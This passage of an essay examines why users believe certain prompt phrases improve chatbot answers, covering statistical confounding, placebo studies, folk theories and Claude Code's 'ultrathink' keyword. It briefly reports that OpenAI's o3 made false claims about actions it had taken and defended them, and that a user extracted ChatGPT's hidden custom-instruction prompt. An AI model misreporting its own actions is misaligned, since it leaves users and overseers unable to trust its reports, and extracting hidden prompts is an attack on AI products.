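The phrase does nothing in either period, but over both periods it appears to add 18 percentage points. The reason is that 80 percent of the prompts with the phrase came after the repair, against only 20 percent of the prompts without it. The false effect is the difference between those shares multiplied by the size of the improvement:

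$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times 30 = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

The repair could also explain why she starts using the phrase more often. She tries it now and then, and adopts it when the repair makes her next few attempts succeed, so the repair causes both the better answers and the habit.

If she had sent 20,000 prompts in the same proportions, the phrase would still have appeared to add 18 points, and she would have been more certain of it. More data would have helped the 216 users with three lucky successes, whose illusion would fade if they kept counting and compared results with and without the phrase. She could have avoided her error by using the phrase in half of her prompts both before and after the repair. The success rates with and without it would then both have been about 65 percent.

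A hidden fault has the opposite effect. If the success rate had fallen from 80 to 50 percent while she was adopting the phrase, her overall success rate would have been 56 percent with it and 74 percent without it. She might then have dropped a harmless phrase.

### How people test their prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), a study by J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, ten people without special training tried to improve a chatbot with a tool called BotDesigner. According to Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises software research, all of them eventually got at least some of the effects they wanted, but none used the tool's interface for testing a prompt systematically on many conversations. They tried to fix errors as they met them, without fully understanding the problems. They had much more trouble evaluating prompts than writing them, particularly in judging whether a prompt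 would keep working in other conversations.

Ten people is a small group, and the model they worked with is now several generations old. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) found similar habits among 16 people using chatbots for help with software. The task and the assistants were different, so it was not a replication. Participants called the prompt-writing guidelines "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts. Only two of the 16 broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted.

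Some of those participants made the opposite of the superstitious mistake and didn't seem to realise that a prompt's wording affected the quality of the answer. One thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Believing that wording makes no difference will keep a person from picking up the career sentence, but also from pasting in the job advertisement.

Trying phrases until one works is a sensible way to get a letter written, but a poor way to learn which phrases help, because the user stops at the first success. Suppose she tries "think carefully", then "you are an expert", then "this is important to me", and the third answer is good. She credits the last phrase, although either of the others might have done as well on another try. To find that out, she would have to keep testing phrases after she had a good letter, and she has no reason to.

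Later failures do not always weaken the belief. In *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study of settings that were supposed to control a social media feed, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often took responsibility when the feed did not meet their expectations. Someone who gets a bad answer with the career sentence can likewise decide that she put it in the wrong place or that the rest of her prompt was unclear, and go on believing that the sentence works.

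### Judging answers by what one expects

Even a careful count depends on which answers the user considers good. If she expects a better letter, she may rate the same letter more generously. Medical researchers control for this with a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Computing researchers have run comparable experiments with AI systems that do nothing.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles online. They told one group that the difficulty would adapt to their errors, another that an AI would adapt it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam, and a third that nothing would adapt. All three groups received the same 20 puzzles in random order. The group told about the error-based system expected to do better than the control group and rated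 its own performance higher afterwards, but the number of errors did not differ significantly. The webcam description had no significant effect on ratings in this experiment, but it did in a follow-up where 100 people each worked both with and without the supposed AI. Their error rates again did not change significantly.

People in the two deceived groups were also more inclined than the control group to agree that the puzzles had adapted well, although the puzzles had not adapted to anyone. On a seven-point scale, their averages were 4.3 and 4.0, compared with 3.5 for the control group, who knew there was no adaptation.

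Warnings do not necessarily remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people kept their positive expectations of a sham AI after using it, even when researchers had described it negatively. In *The Illusion of Performance* (2024), Bosch, Welsch and colleagues misled people about a screen's refresh rate, which is how often it redraws the picture. People performed the same at both supposed rates but still believed what they had been told.

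Higher expectations do not always carry over into later judgments, though. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students each clicked on targets 675 times with an ordinary computer mouse. In some rounds, they believed that a predictive AI was steadying the cursor or that a sensor was adjusting it to their heart rate and perspiration. They expected to do better in those rounds, but they were no faster or more accurate, and afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use and the work no less demanding. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a user who believes in a phrase will like the answers more.

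Dummy controls are perhaps closer to prompt phrases, because the user operates them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues tried to find out why by giving 762 Americans a Twitter feed to browse for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider.

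The original study found that a dummy slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated the effect of providing one at 0.13 points, partly because only about 30 percent of people touched it. Among those who used it, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Merely having the slider on the screen did not help. If this carries over to chatbots, typing a phrase should affect a user's satisfaction more than knowing she could type it, but the effect may be small.

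*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. Being free to word a prompt as they like is therefore probably not enough to make users superstitious. The superstition probably depends mostly on the good answers that follow a particular phrase.

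With a chatbot, a belief can also change the answer. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told people either that a chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. The 300 participants then talked to it for 10 to 30 minutes and judged it as a source of mental health support, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What*. Most people's experience matched what the researchers had led them to expect, although everyone used the same program.

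Half of the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used ELIZA, a much older program that follows simple rules. The effect appeared only with GPT-3. People who thought the GPT-3 chatbot cared about them became more positive towards it, and its replies became more positive in turn, whereas ELIZA could not adapt in that way.

A phrase that does nothing by itself could still improve an answer by changing what else the user writes. A user who types that a letter matters to her career may go on to describe the job more fully, which would improve the letter. To test the phrase alone, she would have to add it to a finished prompt and change nothing else.

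None of these experiments asked people to grade chatbot answers that they believed came from prompts containing a favourite phrase. Researchers could easily test this by showing users two answers to the same plain prompt, telling them falsely that one prompt had included the phrase, and asking which answer they preferred. So far, the evidence for the placebo explanation of prompt rituals comes from experiments with puzzles, mice and feeds, and from one chatbot experiment about motives rather than wording.

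An inclination to think carefully may not protect people much from superstitions about AI. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to find the AI's more believable, even after accounting for age, education, attitudes to AI and other traits. People who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking did not rate the AI predictions as significantly less valid.

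Participants who received positive predictions rated them about 1.2 points more valid on a seven-point scale than those who received negative ones. The study measured belief in predictions, not in prompt phrases, and a correlation does not show that believing in astrology makes people trust AI. Still, the study suggests that people who believe in prompt rituals need not be unusually careless thinkers.

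### When an untested phrase is worth using

A person can have good reason to do something that probably does not work. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko made this argument about animals in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be running from the wind. If running costs little and the rare predator would kill it, natural selection can still favour running every time. In its simplest form, the condition is

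$$p \times b > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the two events are really connected, $b$ is the benefit of acting if they are, and $c$ is the cost of acting. When $b$ is large compared with $c$, an animal can be wrong most of the time and still do better than one that waits for proof.

Suppose the career sentence takes two seconds to paste in and, if it works, saves the user a ten-minute rewrite once in every 20 prompts, or an average of 30 seconds per prompt. The inequality then holds whenever $p$ is greater than 2/30, or about 7 percent. A user who gives the sentence a 10 percent chance of working can expect it to save her three seconds per prompt, which is more than the two seconds it takes to paste, so she is right to use it even though she thinks it is probably useless.

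But the simple inequality leaves out the possibility that the phrase makes answers worse, as Anthropic's length limit did in Claude Code. If $q$ is the probability of harm and $h$ is its size, the condition becomes

$$p \times b - q \times h > c$$

Suppose the user also gives the sentence a 5 percent chance of wasting 30 seconds of her time per prompt. Her expected gain falls from 3 seconds to 1.5, less than the two seconds it takes to paste the sentence. A keyboard shortcut would cut the pasting time to almost nothing and make the sentence worth using again. When a sentence takes so little time to add, the decision depends mainly on whether it is more likely to help than to harm, and she can learn little about that from a few lucky successes.

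Users also have less reason than animals to act without proof, because an animal cannot safely stand still at every second rustle to see what happens. A user who leaves the sentence out of half her prompts risks only a few dull letters. A fair test of a small effect takes more tries than most people expect, but it is soon worth the effort if she plans to use the sentence for years or put it in a template for a whole company.

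Foster and Kokko extended their model to animals that cannot tell several kinds of event apart. Such an animal may do best to respond to all of them, including some that never signal danger. Prompt templates put users in a similar position. If one line of a template helps and four do nothing, the template as a whole satisfies the inequality, and a user without time to test each line separately can reasonably paste in all five. She would be wrong, however, to conclude that all five work and to recommend one of the useless four to a friend.

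## What users believe about chatbots and how phrases spread

A user who recommends the career sentence to a friend will probably say why she thinks it works. She might explain that the chatbot tries harder when it knows the stakes are high. Even if the friend forgets the sentence, she can use the explanation to invent her own phrases. Researchers studied such folk theories long before chatbots, and one of the best-known studies is about central heating.

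### Thermostats

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) examined how Americans thought their thermostats worked. He called an explanation a folk theory if a social group shared it, people had learned it from everyday experience or from one another, and it guided what they did. Thermostats were a convenient subject because schools do not teach about them and a device can record how people set a single dial.

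Kempton drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use and eight more focused interviews with 12 people about heating. He also had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey houses, but no interviews with the people who lived there.

Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. A man Kempton calls Bill compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. They reject the valve theory because the furnace runs at a constant rate.

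Kempton estimated from small samples that between 25 and 50 percent of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. At least five of his 12 interviewees did. In a survey of 43 college students, between 24 and 46 percent would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted to heat a cold house faster, depending on what the researchers had asked them just before.

The New Jersey records fit the idea that theories guide behaviour. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people got up, came home or went to bed. In another, someone adjusted it at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake, which would make sense if she believed she had to balance the heat by hand. Kempton acknowledged that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same pattern. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, examined 12 months of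 records from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of households rarely or never touched the controls. The theory those people hold may make no practical difference.

Kempton's most surprising claim was that the wrong theory could serve people well. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a valve will conclude that a lower setting overnight saves fuel, and she is right. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that this saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house in the morning. He was right about the thermostat but did not know that a cooler house loses less heat. People can hold the feedback theory without making his mistake, so Kempton may have been too generous to the valve theory. But he showed that a person can act sensibly for a mistaken reason. Similarly, a user who believes that a chatbot "tries harder"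 for important tasks may explain who will read her letter and when it is due, and those details would help whether or not her belief is true.

People can also keep a folk theory despite evidence against it. Bill remembered that his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off at night, which would not happen if the thermostat worked like a valve. Under Kempton's questioning, he worked out a partial feedback theory, but he treated his parents' thermostat as a special, more sophisticated kind. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the new theory and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. Bill also called himself "ignorant" about thermostats, although he had a detailed theory and rules for acting on it. People who say they have no idea how chatbots work may likewise have firm views about what to type.

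### News feeds

Facebook's News Feed was harder to understand than a thermostat, which works the same way every winter. Facebook chose which posts to show with an algorithm that used close to 100,000 factors, and many people did not know that it was choosing.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and income. They asked each person whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

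The researchers then showed the participants a tool called FeedVis, which displayed all their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had chosen to show. Those who had not known about the filtering were surprised and angry at first. Participants had often thought that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them. The paper's title comes from a participant who had judged a friendship by what the feed displayed.

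Twelve of the 15 people who already knew about the filtering had worked it out by noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others. The other three had learned about it from other people or the news. When Eslami and colleagues wrote to the participants two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as before, but they were using Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

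In 2016, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* described 10 folk theories among 40 Facebook users. Researchers interviewed the users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and also built an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. Finding as many as 10 theories about one feature of one website suggests that using a system does not lead everyone to the same explanation.

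Some Facebook users had their own version of a prompt ritual. Eslami and colleagues cite research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook gave more prominence to posts containing commercial keywords.

Beliefs about a feed can also change the feed. Taina Bucher, a media researcher, contacted 25 Facebook users who had complained on Twitter about their feeds or found them confusing. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her study, users' ideas about the algorithm changed what they did online, which in turn affected the algorithm. A person who starts liking her sister's posts to see more of them may therefore see more. A chatbot's weights do not change while people use it, so repeating a useless phrase cannot make it effective. The closest equivalent to the feed's adjustment is a chatbot's memory, which may store the fact that a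 user's letters matter to her career.

When a platform changes, its users have to decide whether their theories about it still apply. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *"Algorithms ruin everything"*, studied tweets from the #RIPTwitter protest, which began when users heard that Twitter planned to rank their timelines by algorithm. These users knew a change was coming and debated its effects under one hashtag before they had seen it. Chatbot users who aren't told about an update don't know that their theories may need revising, so they are more likely to keep them and look for a better phrase.

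### What people believe about chatbots

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups of people with no special training and found that they had folk theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users can expect of it. Participants built these theories by using chatbots, comparing them to familiar objects, and taking technical terms such as "machine learning" in their ordinary sense. That term in particular could easily mislead people, because it suggests that the chatbot learns from each conversation. The theories affected how people used the chatbots.

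In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched people act on their theories about chatbots. They recruited 20 people from a London university, 17 of them women, who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Each participant used Copilot to research the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out, thinking aloud while an interviewer watched.

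Almost everyone had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some people included as much description as they could because they believed a more detailed prompt would produce a more detailed answer. Others split a task into several short prompts because they believed Copilot would miss details in a long one. Others wrote as they would to a person because they thought Copilot responded like one. Each strategy followed from the belief behind it, so advice to write longer prompts would probably not persuade someone who still believed Copilot missed details in them.

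The participants learned their strategies mainly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. None mentioned using guidance from the company that made the chatbot. One had seen posts that recommended telling ChatGPT to assume it is an expert before it reads a paper, and had searched "multiple times" for prompts to use.

When Copilot did not find what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt, much as Facebook users had blamed their own scrolling. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, however, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot answers, and the participants variously held the companies, the model and the users responsible. Changing the wording is an obvious next step for users who blame their own prompts, while those who blame the company can only complain or switch to another product.

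Most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised what it found. They were mostly right, since Copilot does search the web and base its answers on the results. But this view also misled many into believing that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed, and that a differently worded question would get a different answer. Someone who believes both things will attribute any difference between two answers to her rewording. She has no reason to send the original prompt again, although that is the simplest way to find out how much the answers vary by chance.

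O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) collected similar beliefs about programming with chatbots in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. They held a workshop where about 45 software researchers pooled their experience, then looked for signs of the same beliefs in 500 conversations about Python code. They cite a study in which students were "alarmed" that resubmitting a prompt could produce a different program. Another common belief was that giving the model more information always helps. In one story from the workshop, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

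The conversations record only what people typed, so O'Brien and colleagues could identify possible misconceptions but not prove that anyone held them. A user who asks a chatbot without web access to open a link may just be seeing whether it works. Whether a belief is a misconception also depends on the date. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python code, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on and later by default. A subscriber's mistaken assumption that ChatGPT tested its code would then have become more accurate, even if she didn't know about the tool.

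### Asking the chatbot about itself

None of the 20 people in the Copilot study asked Copilot how it produced its answers. They would have learned little by asking, because a chatbot is a poor source of information about how it works.

A language model writes about itself the way it writes about anything else, by producing one likely word after another. It can repeat what its training text or system prompt contains, so it may give its correct name if the system prompt includes it. But the text it receives usually omits many facts that would explain a strange answer, such as whether a router passed over a stronger model, whether an engineer changed the sampling software that morning, or what another random sample would have produced. O'Brien and colleagues list "Which model are you?" among the questions that people wrongly expect a chatbot to answer reliably.

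Chatbots' answers are even less reliable when users ask for reasons. O'Brien and colleagues describe a developer who asked a chatbot why it had suggested some code and was confident that the explanation would reflect how the model had arrived at it. They call this belief "native explainability". The explanation may make sense and still be wrong, because the model composes it afterwards. They also quote an analysis showing that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, frequently made false claims about actions it had taken and defended them when users challenged it.

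If the user with the career sentence asks the chatbot whether mentioning her career improved the letter, her question already contains a theory, and the chatbot can easily write a persuasive paragraph supporting it. That paragraph would not be evidence, since the model has not compared letters written with and without the sentence. She would also get a different paragraph if she asked again. A log kept by the surrounding software is much better evidence because the software records the model's name at the time. The Codex subscriber found out from such a log that an older model was answering.

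### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) examines users' actual prompts rather than what users say about them in interviews. The researchers took 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. They labelled each prompt with the help of two language models, then checked the labels and corrected any errors.

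| Feature of the prompt | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or sociable wording, such as "please" | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| A direct command, such as "translate the song" | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| A fragment, or pasted text with no instruction | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| The task is stated outright (among requests for a task) | 62.9% | 48.0% |

The biggest change was that fewer prompts stated the task. A user who might have written "translate this to English" in 2023 might have written only "to English" by 2025. Follow-up messages such as "try again" account for part of the change, because they depend on what came before. But the share of opening prompts that stated the task also fell, from 67.6 to 55.4 percent. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now expect the system to work out what they mean.

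The figures cannot show that any one person changed her habits. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, and the newcomers may have written differently from the start. People may also share conversations because they went unusually well or were funny. The labels depend on judgment too, and the researchers did not measure how often they agreed with each other. Still, people were typing less on average, so the prompts do not suggest that the general public was adding more special phrases.

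A smaller, preliminary sample associated with r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people discuss prompting, showed the opposite trend. If that result holds up, enthusiasts are making their prompts longer and more explicit while most people make theirs shorter. Someone who learns about prompting from forums would then overestimate how much ritual other people use.

### How a phrase spreads

Two media researchers have described how beliefs about algorithms pass between people. Bishop (2019), in *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip*, studied beauty vloggers who exchanged theories about what YouTube's algorithm rewarded and acted on them to protect their audience and income. She called this talk algorithmic gossip and treated it as a way for people to pool what they know when a company explains little. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, used the term algorithmic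 folklore for informal beliefs and stories about how platforms moderate users, which can conflict with what the companies say.

Gunderson (2025) followed one prompt in detail in *Don't worry about formalities*. In 2024, the X user @eigenrobot posted three versions of their custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every chat. The instructions ask ChatGPT to be informal and sarcastic, and to disagree rather than flatter. The text became known as the eigenprompt. Users bookmarked the October version about 7,700 times and the April and December versions about 3,300 times each.

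In February 2025, another user posted Claude's advice on how to dance to electronic music. Many replies ignored the advice and asked how the user had got the chatbot to write like that. Others recognized the prompt. One wrote that they could "smell eigenprompt from a mile out", and another said its tone drove them insane. The user confirmed having used it by linking to @eigenrobot's October post.

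Gunderson also found users posting versions of the prompt adjusted to their own tastes and discussing the results they got with different models. Some of the wording contains folk theories. For example, the prompt includes an instruction to respond dismissively to irritating requests, which seems to imply that a request can irritate the model. Anyone who copies the whole prompt copies that assumption too, whether or not they have thought about it.

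The eigenprompt clearly affects tone, since strangers could recognise the result even when Claude had produced it from instructions written for ChatGPT. This does not show whether the answers are more accurate. Readers can notice sarcasm in a single reply, but they would need to check many to notice a small change in the number of errors. The bookmarks are also weak evidence of quality, because people can save a prompt without trying it.

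People who make AI images spread phrases in a similar way. According to Gunderson, most research on prompting as part of online culture has been about images. In *A taxonomy of prompt modifiers for text-to-image generation*, Oppenlaender (2023) sorted the words that users add to their image descriptions and called one group quality boosters. Typical examples are "highly detailed" and "trending on ArtStation" (a website for professional artists). Boosters can work because image models learn from pictures paired with text. If these words often accompany polished pictures, including them makes a polished picture more likely. A booster may lose its effect on a model trained with different captions, but people can keep copying it from old prompts.

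In *Prompt together*, Balducci and Ugolini (2026) found Reddit users revising a prompt together. They collected 998 threads and 2,862 comments from the forum r/PromptEngineering in early 2026, along with nearly 13,000 messages from a chat server called Learn AI Together. In one popular thread, a user offered a free template that had taken 90 minutes to write and supposedly improved different models' output on many kinds of task. The user blamed bad answers on unstructured prompts, not on the model. A day's work on readers' feedback led to a second version with more features.

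Balducci and Ugolini interpret this as a community improving a prompt through about 1,200 contributions. But the figure in the user's post is the number of shares, and a person can share a template without testing it or suggesting changes. The second version may have been better or only longer. Someone would have had to run both versions on the same tasks to find out, and a reader who wants to thank the author has no reason to do that.

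Some users are also more likely than others to post on forums. In the earlier example, 216 of the 1,000 imaginary users had three successes in a row with a useless phrase by chance alone. Suppose one in ten of those 216 people recommends the phrase online and everyone else says nothing. A newcomer would then find no complaints and about 22 independent recommendations, all of which could be honest.

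In some communities, people do report prompts that disappointed them. *Do you even have a system prompt?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged readers to write personal instructions for their chatbots at once and promised that this would make the model at least slightly better. Commenters shared their own instructions, but some readers objected. One wrote that lines such as "make sure to double-check everything" made the model seem careful without making it any more careful. Another adopted a system prompt after reading the thread but a week later planned to delete it, because it seemed to do nothing in ChatGPT and Claude followed it too zealously. These objections were based on personal impressions, as the recommendations were, but a reader who saw both would at least know that the question was open.

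Crediting the author of a phrase helps users trace where it came from. *A Hypothesis and Four Theses*, an article about algorithmic folklore, notes that people usually think of folklore as informal and authorless. The eigenprompt, however, has a known author, and anyone who follows the link can see when @eigenrobot wrote it and for which product. People usually share the career sentence without a name, date or model, so someone who gets it from a colleague cannot tell that it became well known in 2023, when people were using much older models.

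A prompt written for one model can make a later model perform worse. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* (2025) describes a blogger who complained that Claude 4 models could not manage even simple copyediting. The paper's writer doubted this, investigated, and found that an old ChatGPT system prompt was the cause. The blogger had formed a low opinion of the new models because of instructions meant for a different model. The remedy was to delete some instructions, though it would have been easy to add more instead.

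### Who gives a phrase authority

Most people cannot test every phrase they come across, so they consider who is recommending it. An experienced forum user may have tried a template hundreds of times. Her experience is some evidence of whether the template works, particularly if she says which tasks she tried and where it failed. It is weaker evidence if she has used the template every time, because she has no results without it to compare.

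Companies that sell prompts or prompting tools have more to gain, because they benefit when readers believe that wording is the main obstacle to good answers. In one comment that Balducci and Ugolini quote, a user praised another person's writing tips, added some advice and then mentioned a product that "helps with this". A different user noticed that everyone on the forum seemed to specify a role, a context, a goal, some data and an output, and asked whether people would use a tool that applied this structure automatically. Balducci and Ugolini treat such comments as additions to a shared store of knowledge, and they may be, but they may also serve a seller's interests.

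AI companies are in a better position than users to know whether a phrase works, because they can test it on thousands of tasks. The Copilot interviews suggest that ordinary users do not always read the companies' guides, and some enthusiasts pay more attention to the prompts that companies write for their own products. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in July 2023, a user got ChatGPT to reveal the accompanying hidden text, which included an instruction to "quietly think about" whether a request was related to the user's profile. Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, was surprised that OpenAI would need such wording. Readers could reasonably infer that the company had found it useful, although the hidden text contains no test results and an engineer could have copied the phrase out of habit.

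Research papers give advice a different kind of authority, but their findings often lose detail as people repeat them. The 2023 paper that used the career sentence as its lead example tested emotional phrases on particular models and tasks. A list of tips may reduce its results to the claim that scientists have proved that emotional prompts work. A reader cannot tell from the list how large the improvement was or whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model.

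Executives can make a phrase famous with one remark. In May 2025, Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said on the *All-In* podcast that AI models tend to do better when people threaten them. He was in a position to know, but he named no model or task and gave no figures, so listeners could not tell whether he was describing an experiment or an anecdote. Only controlled tests can settle whether threats work. According to Šekrst and Karlić, Sam Altman put the cost to OpenAI of users' politeness at tens of millions a year and called it "money well spent". Altman was talking about electricity and manners. He did not say that "please" improves an answer, but someone who hears the remark second-hand could easily think he did.

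Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that even researchers can hold folk theories alongside technical explanations. One of the six misconceptions is that a language model can produce only the average of the internet. Lin attributes bland answers largely to product choices, such as cautious system prompts and sampling settings that favour the most likely words. Users who think blandness is inevitable will not bother to ask for a different style, though Lin's explanation gives them a reason to.

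### Magic or practical learning

People who write prompts often joke that they are casting spells. In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, the anthropologists Malefyt and Artz (2026) argue that good prompting does work as a kind of ritual magic, and they mean it as praise. They do not claim that anything spiritual happens. They draw on the anthropologist Stanley Tambiah, who held that people should judge a magical rite by whether it brings about the right result rather than whether it is true. They also draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some words do things as well as describe them, as when an official pronounces a couple married.

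Malefyt and Artz say that an effective prompt uses clear and specific language, gives the model context, and puts the steps in a suitable order. One of their examples replaces "Help me plan a trip to London" with a request for a week in July for a family of four who want to see West End shows, eat at well-reviewed Indian or Pakistani restaurants and avoid historic sites. Their case studies come from research tools that Artz built, which use long prompts to make the model act as an expert researcher and take it through the stages of analysing interviews.

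This advice is sensible, but magic is not needed to explain it. The longer London prompt works better because it includes what the family wants, which a human travel agent would also need to know. Malefyt and Artz also go too far when they say that the quality of an answer depends "entirely" on how carefully someone constructs the prompt, since it also depends on the model, the settings and chance. The case studies do not compare the prompts' results with those of plainer prompts, so a reader cannot tell whether the line about an expert researcher made any difference.

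The magic comparison is more useful for explaining why people repeat some phrases so exactly. According to Bronisław Malinowski, whom Malefyt and Artz cite, Trobriand Islanders believed that a spell's force came from saying it correctly. A user who is afraid to change one word of a template because it might stop working treats it in much the same way. A small change can alter the answer, but it doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

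Other researchers see prompting rituals as a product of ordinary practical learning. In the forums that Balducci and Ugolini studied, people posted a problem, others suggested a fix, and the thread remained for the next person with the same problem. Cooks and gardeners learn from one another in this way, and they also end up with a mix of sound methods and superstitions. On this view, a bad tip survives because forum users have no good way to test it, not because they are drawn to magic.

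Both descriptions can apply to the same person, who may have learned from experience to include the job advertisement but also paste in the career sentence word for word because a colleague did. One way to tell the habits apart is to reword the request without changing its meaning and compare many answers. Rewording the London request should make little difference, because any version that mentions July, the theatre and a family of four gives the chatbot the same information.

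## Phrases that had a real effect

Rewording a request without changing its meaning usually makes little difference, but it once mattered a lot in Claude Code. In April 2025, the program let the model use up to 10,000 tokens for intermediate working before it answered if a programmer wrote "think hard", but only 4,000 if she wrote "think extremely hard". The program searched her text for exact phrases, and "think extremely hard" was not on its list.

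Users who look for special words are therefore not being foolish. A few such words have existed, and the best known is "ultrathink".

### How "ultrathink" worked

Anthropic's advice for Claude Code that spring ranked four phrases by how much thinking they allowed: "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". Willison (2025), in *Claude Code*, wondered whether the model responded to these phrases or the program did. He downloaded the program, made its code readable and found the search. It checked for the largest budget first and stopped at the first match:

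| Thinking budget | Phrases that set it |
|---|---|
| 31,999 tokens | "ultrathink", "think harder", "think intensely", "think longer", "think really hard", "think super hard", "think very hard" |
| 10,000 tokens | "megathink", "think hard", "think more", "think deeply", "think a lot", "think about it" |
| 4,000 tokens | "think" |

The search matched letters, regardless of meaning. "I think the login page is broken" set a budget of 4,000 tokens, and "Don't think about it too much" set one of 10,000. "Consider every possibility with great care" matched nothing, so it had less effect than the made-up word "megathink". A programmer who compared these prompts could have found real differences that no theory about clear writing would explain.

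On 16 January 2026, Anthropic retired the keywords. Decode Claude's *UltraThink is Dead. Long Live Extended Thinking*, a post on an unofficial blog, quotes an Anthropic employee announcing that day that "ultrathink" was deprecated and thinking was now on by default. Every prompt to a supported model now got a budget of 31,999 tokens, which previously only the strongest phrases had set, so the word no longer made a difference. Users who wanted more had to change a setting outside the prompt, which could raise the budget to 63,999 tokens on models that allowed longer outputs.

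People who typed "ultrathink" saw a notice: "Ultrathink no longer does anything. Thinking budget is now max by default." Unlike most release notes, it reached them just when they were relying on the old behaviour.

Claude Code had also displayed the word in rainbow colours, and some users missed them. *七色に光る「ultrathink」を取り戻せ!* (roughly, "Bring back the 'ultrathink' that shines in seven colours!"), a 2026 post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, calls the new default more convenient but unsatisfying without the animation. Its writer admitted to using the word proudly on tasks that hardly needed it. Another user had already asked Anthropic to keep the rainbow as a "cosmetic easter egg", and the writer added a heart to that request. Both enjoyed typing the word, which is another reason a phrase can stay in use after it stops working. This was not superstition, because neither thought the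 word still improved answers.

### The word returns with a different function

"Ultrathink" came back on 4 March 2026, less than seven weeks later. Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists its return in the same release that lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6. The word now switched the next turn to high effort rather than setting a token budget.

The effort level affects more than how much Claude thinks. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code sends the effort level with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. At higher levels, Claude also reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. The new keyword therefore changed how thoroughly Claude worked, rather than raising a limit on thinking as the old one had.

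In April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, reminded users that the keyword gave them high effort for a single turn. One commenter found it "hilarious" that Claude Code had four ways to change settings, including "magical chat keywords". Another defended having several methods because each had its own scope, since a settings file could cover a whole project while a keyword covered one turn.

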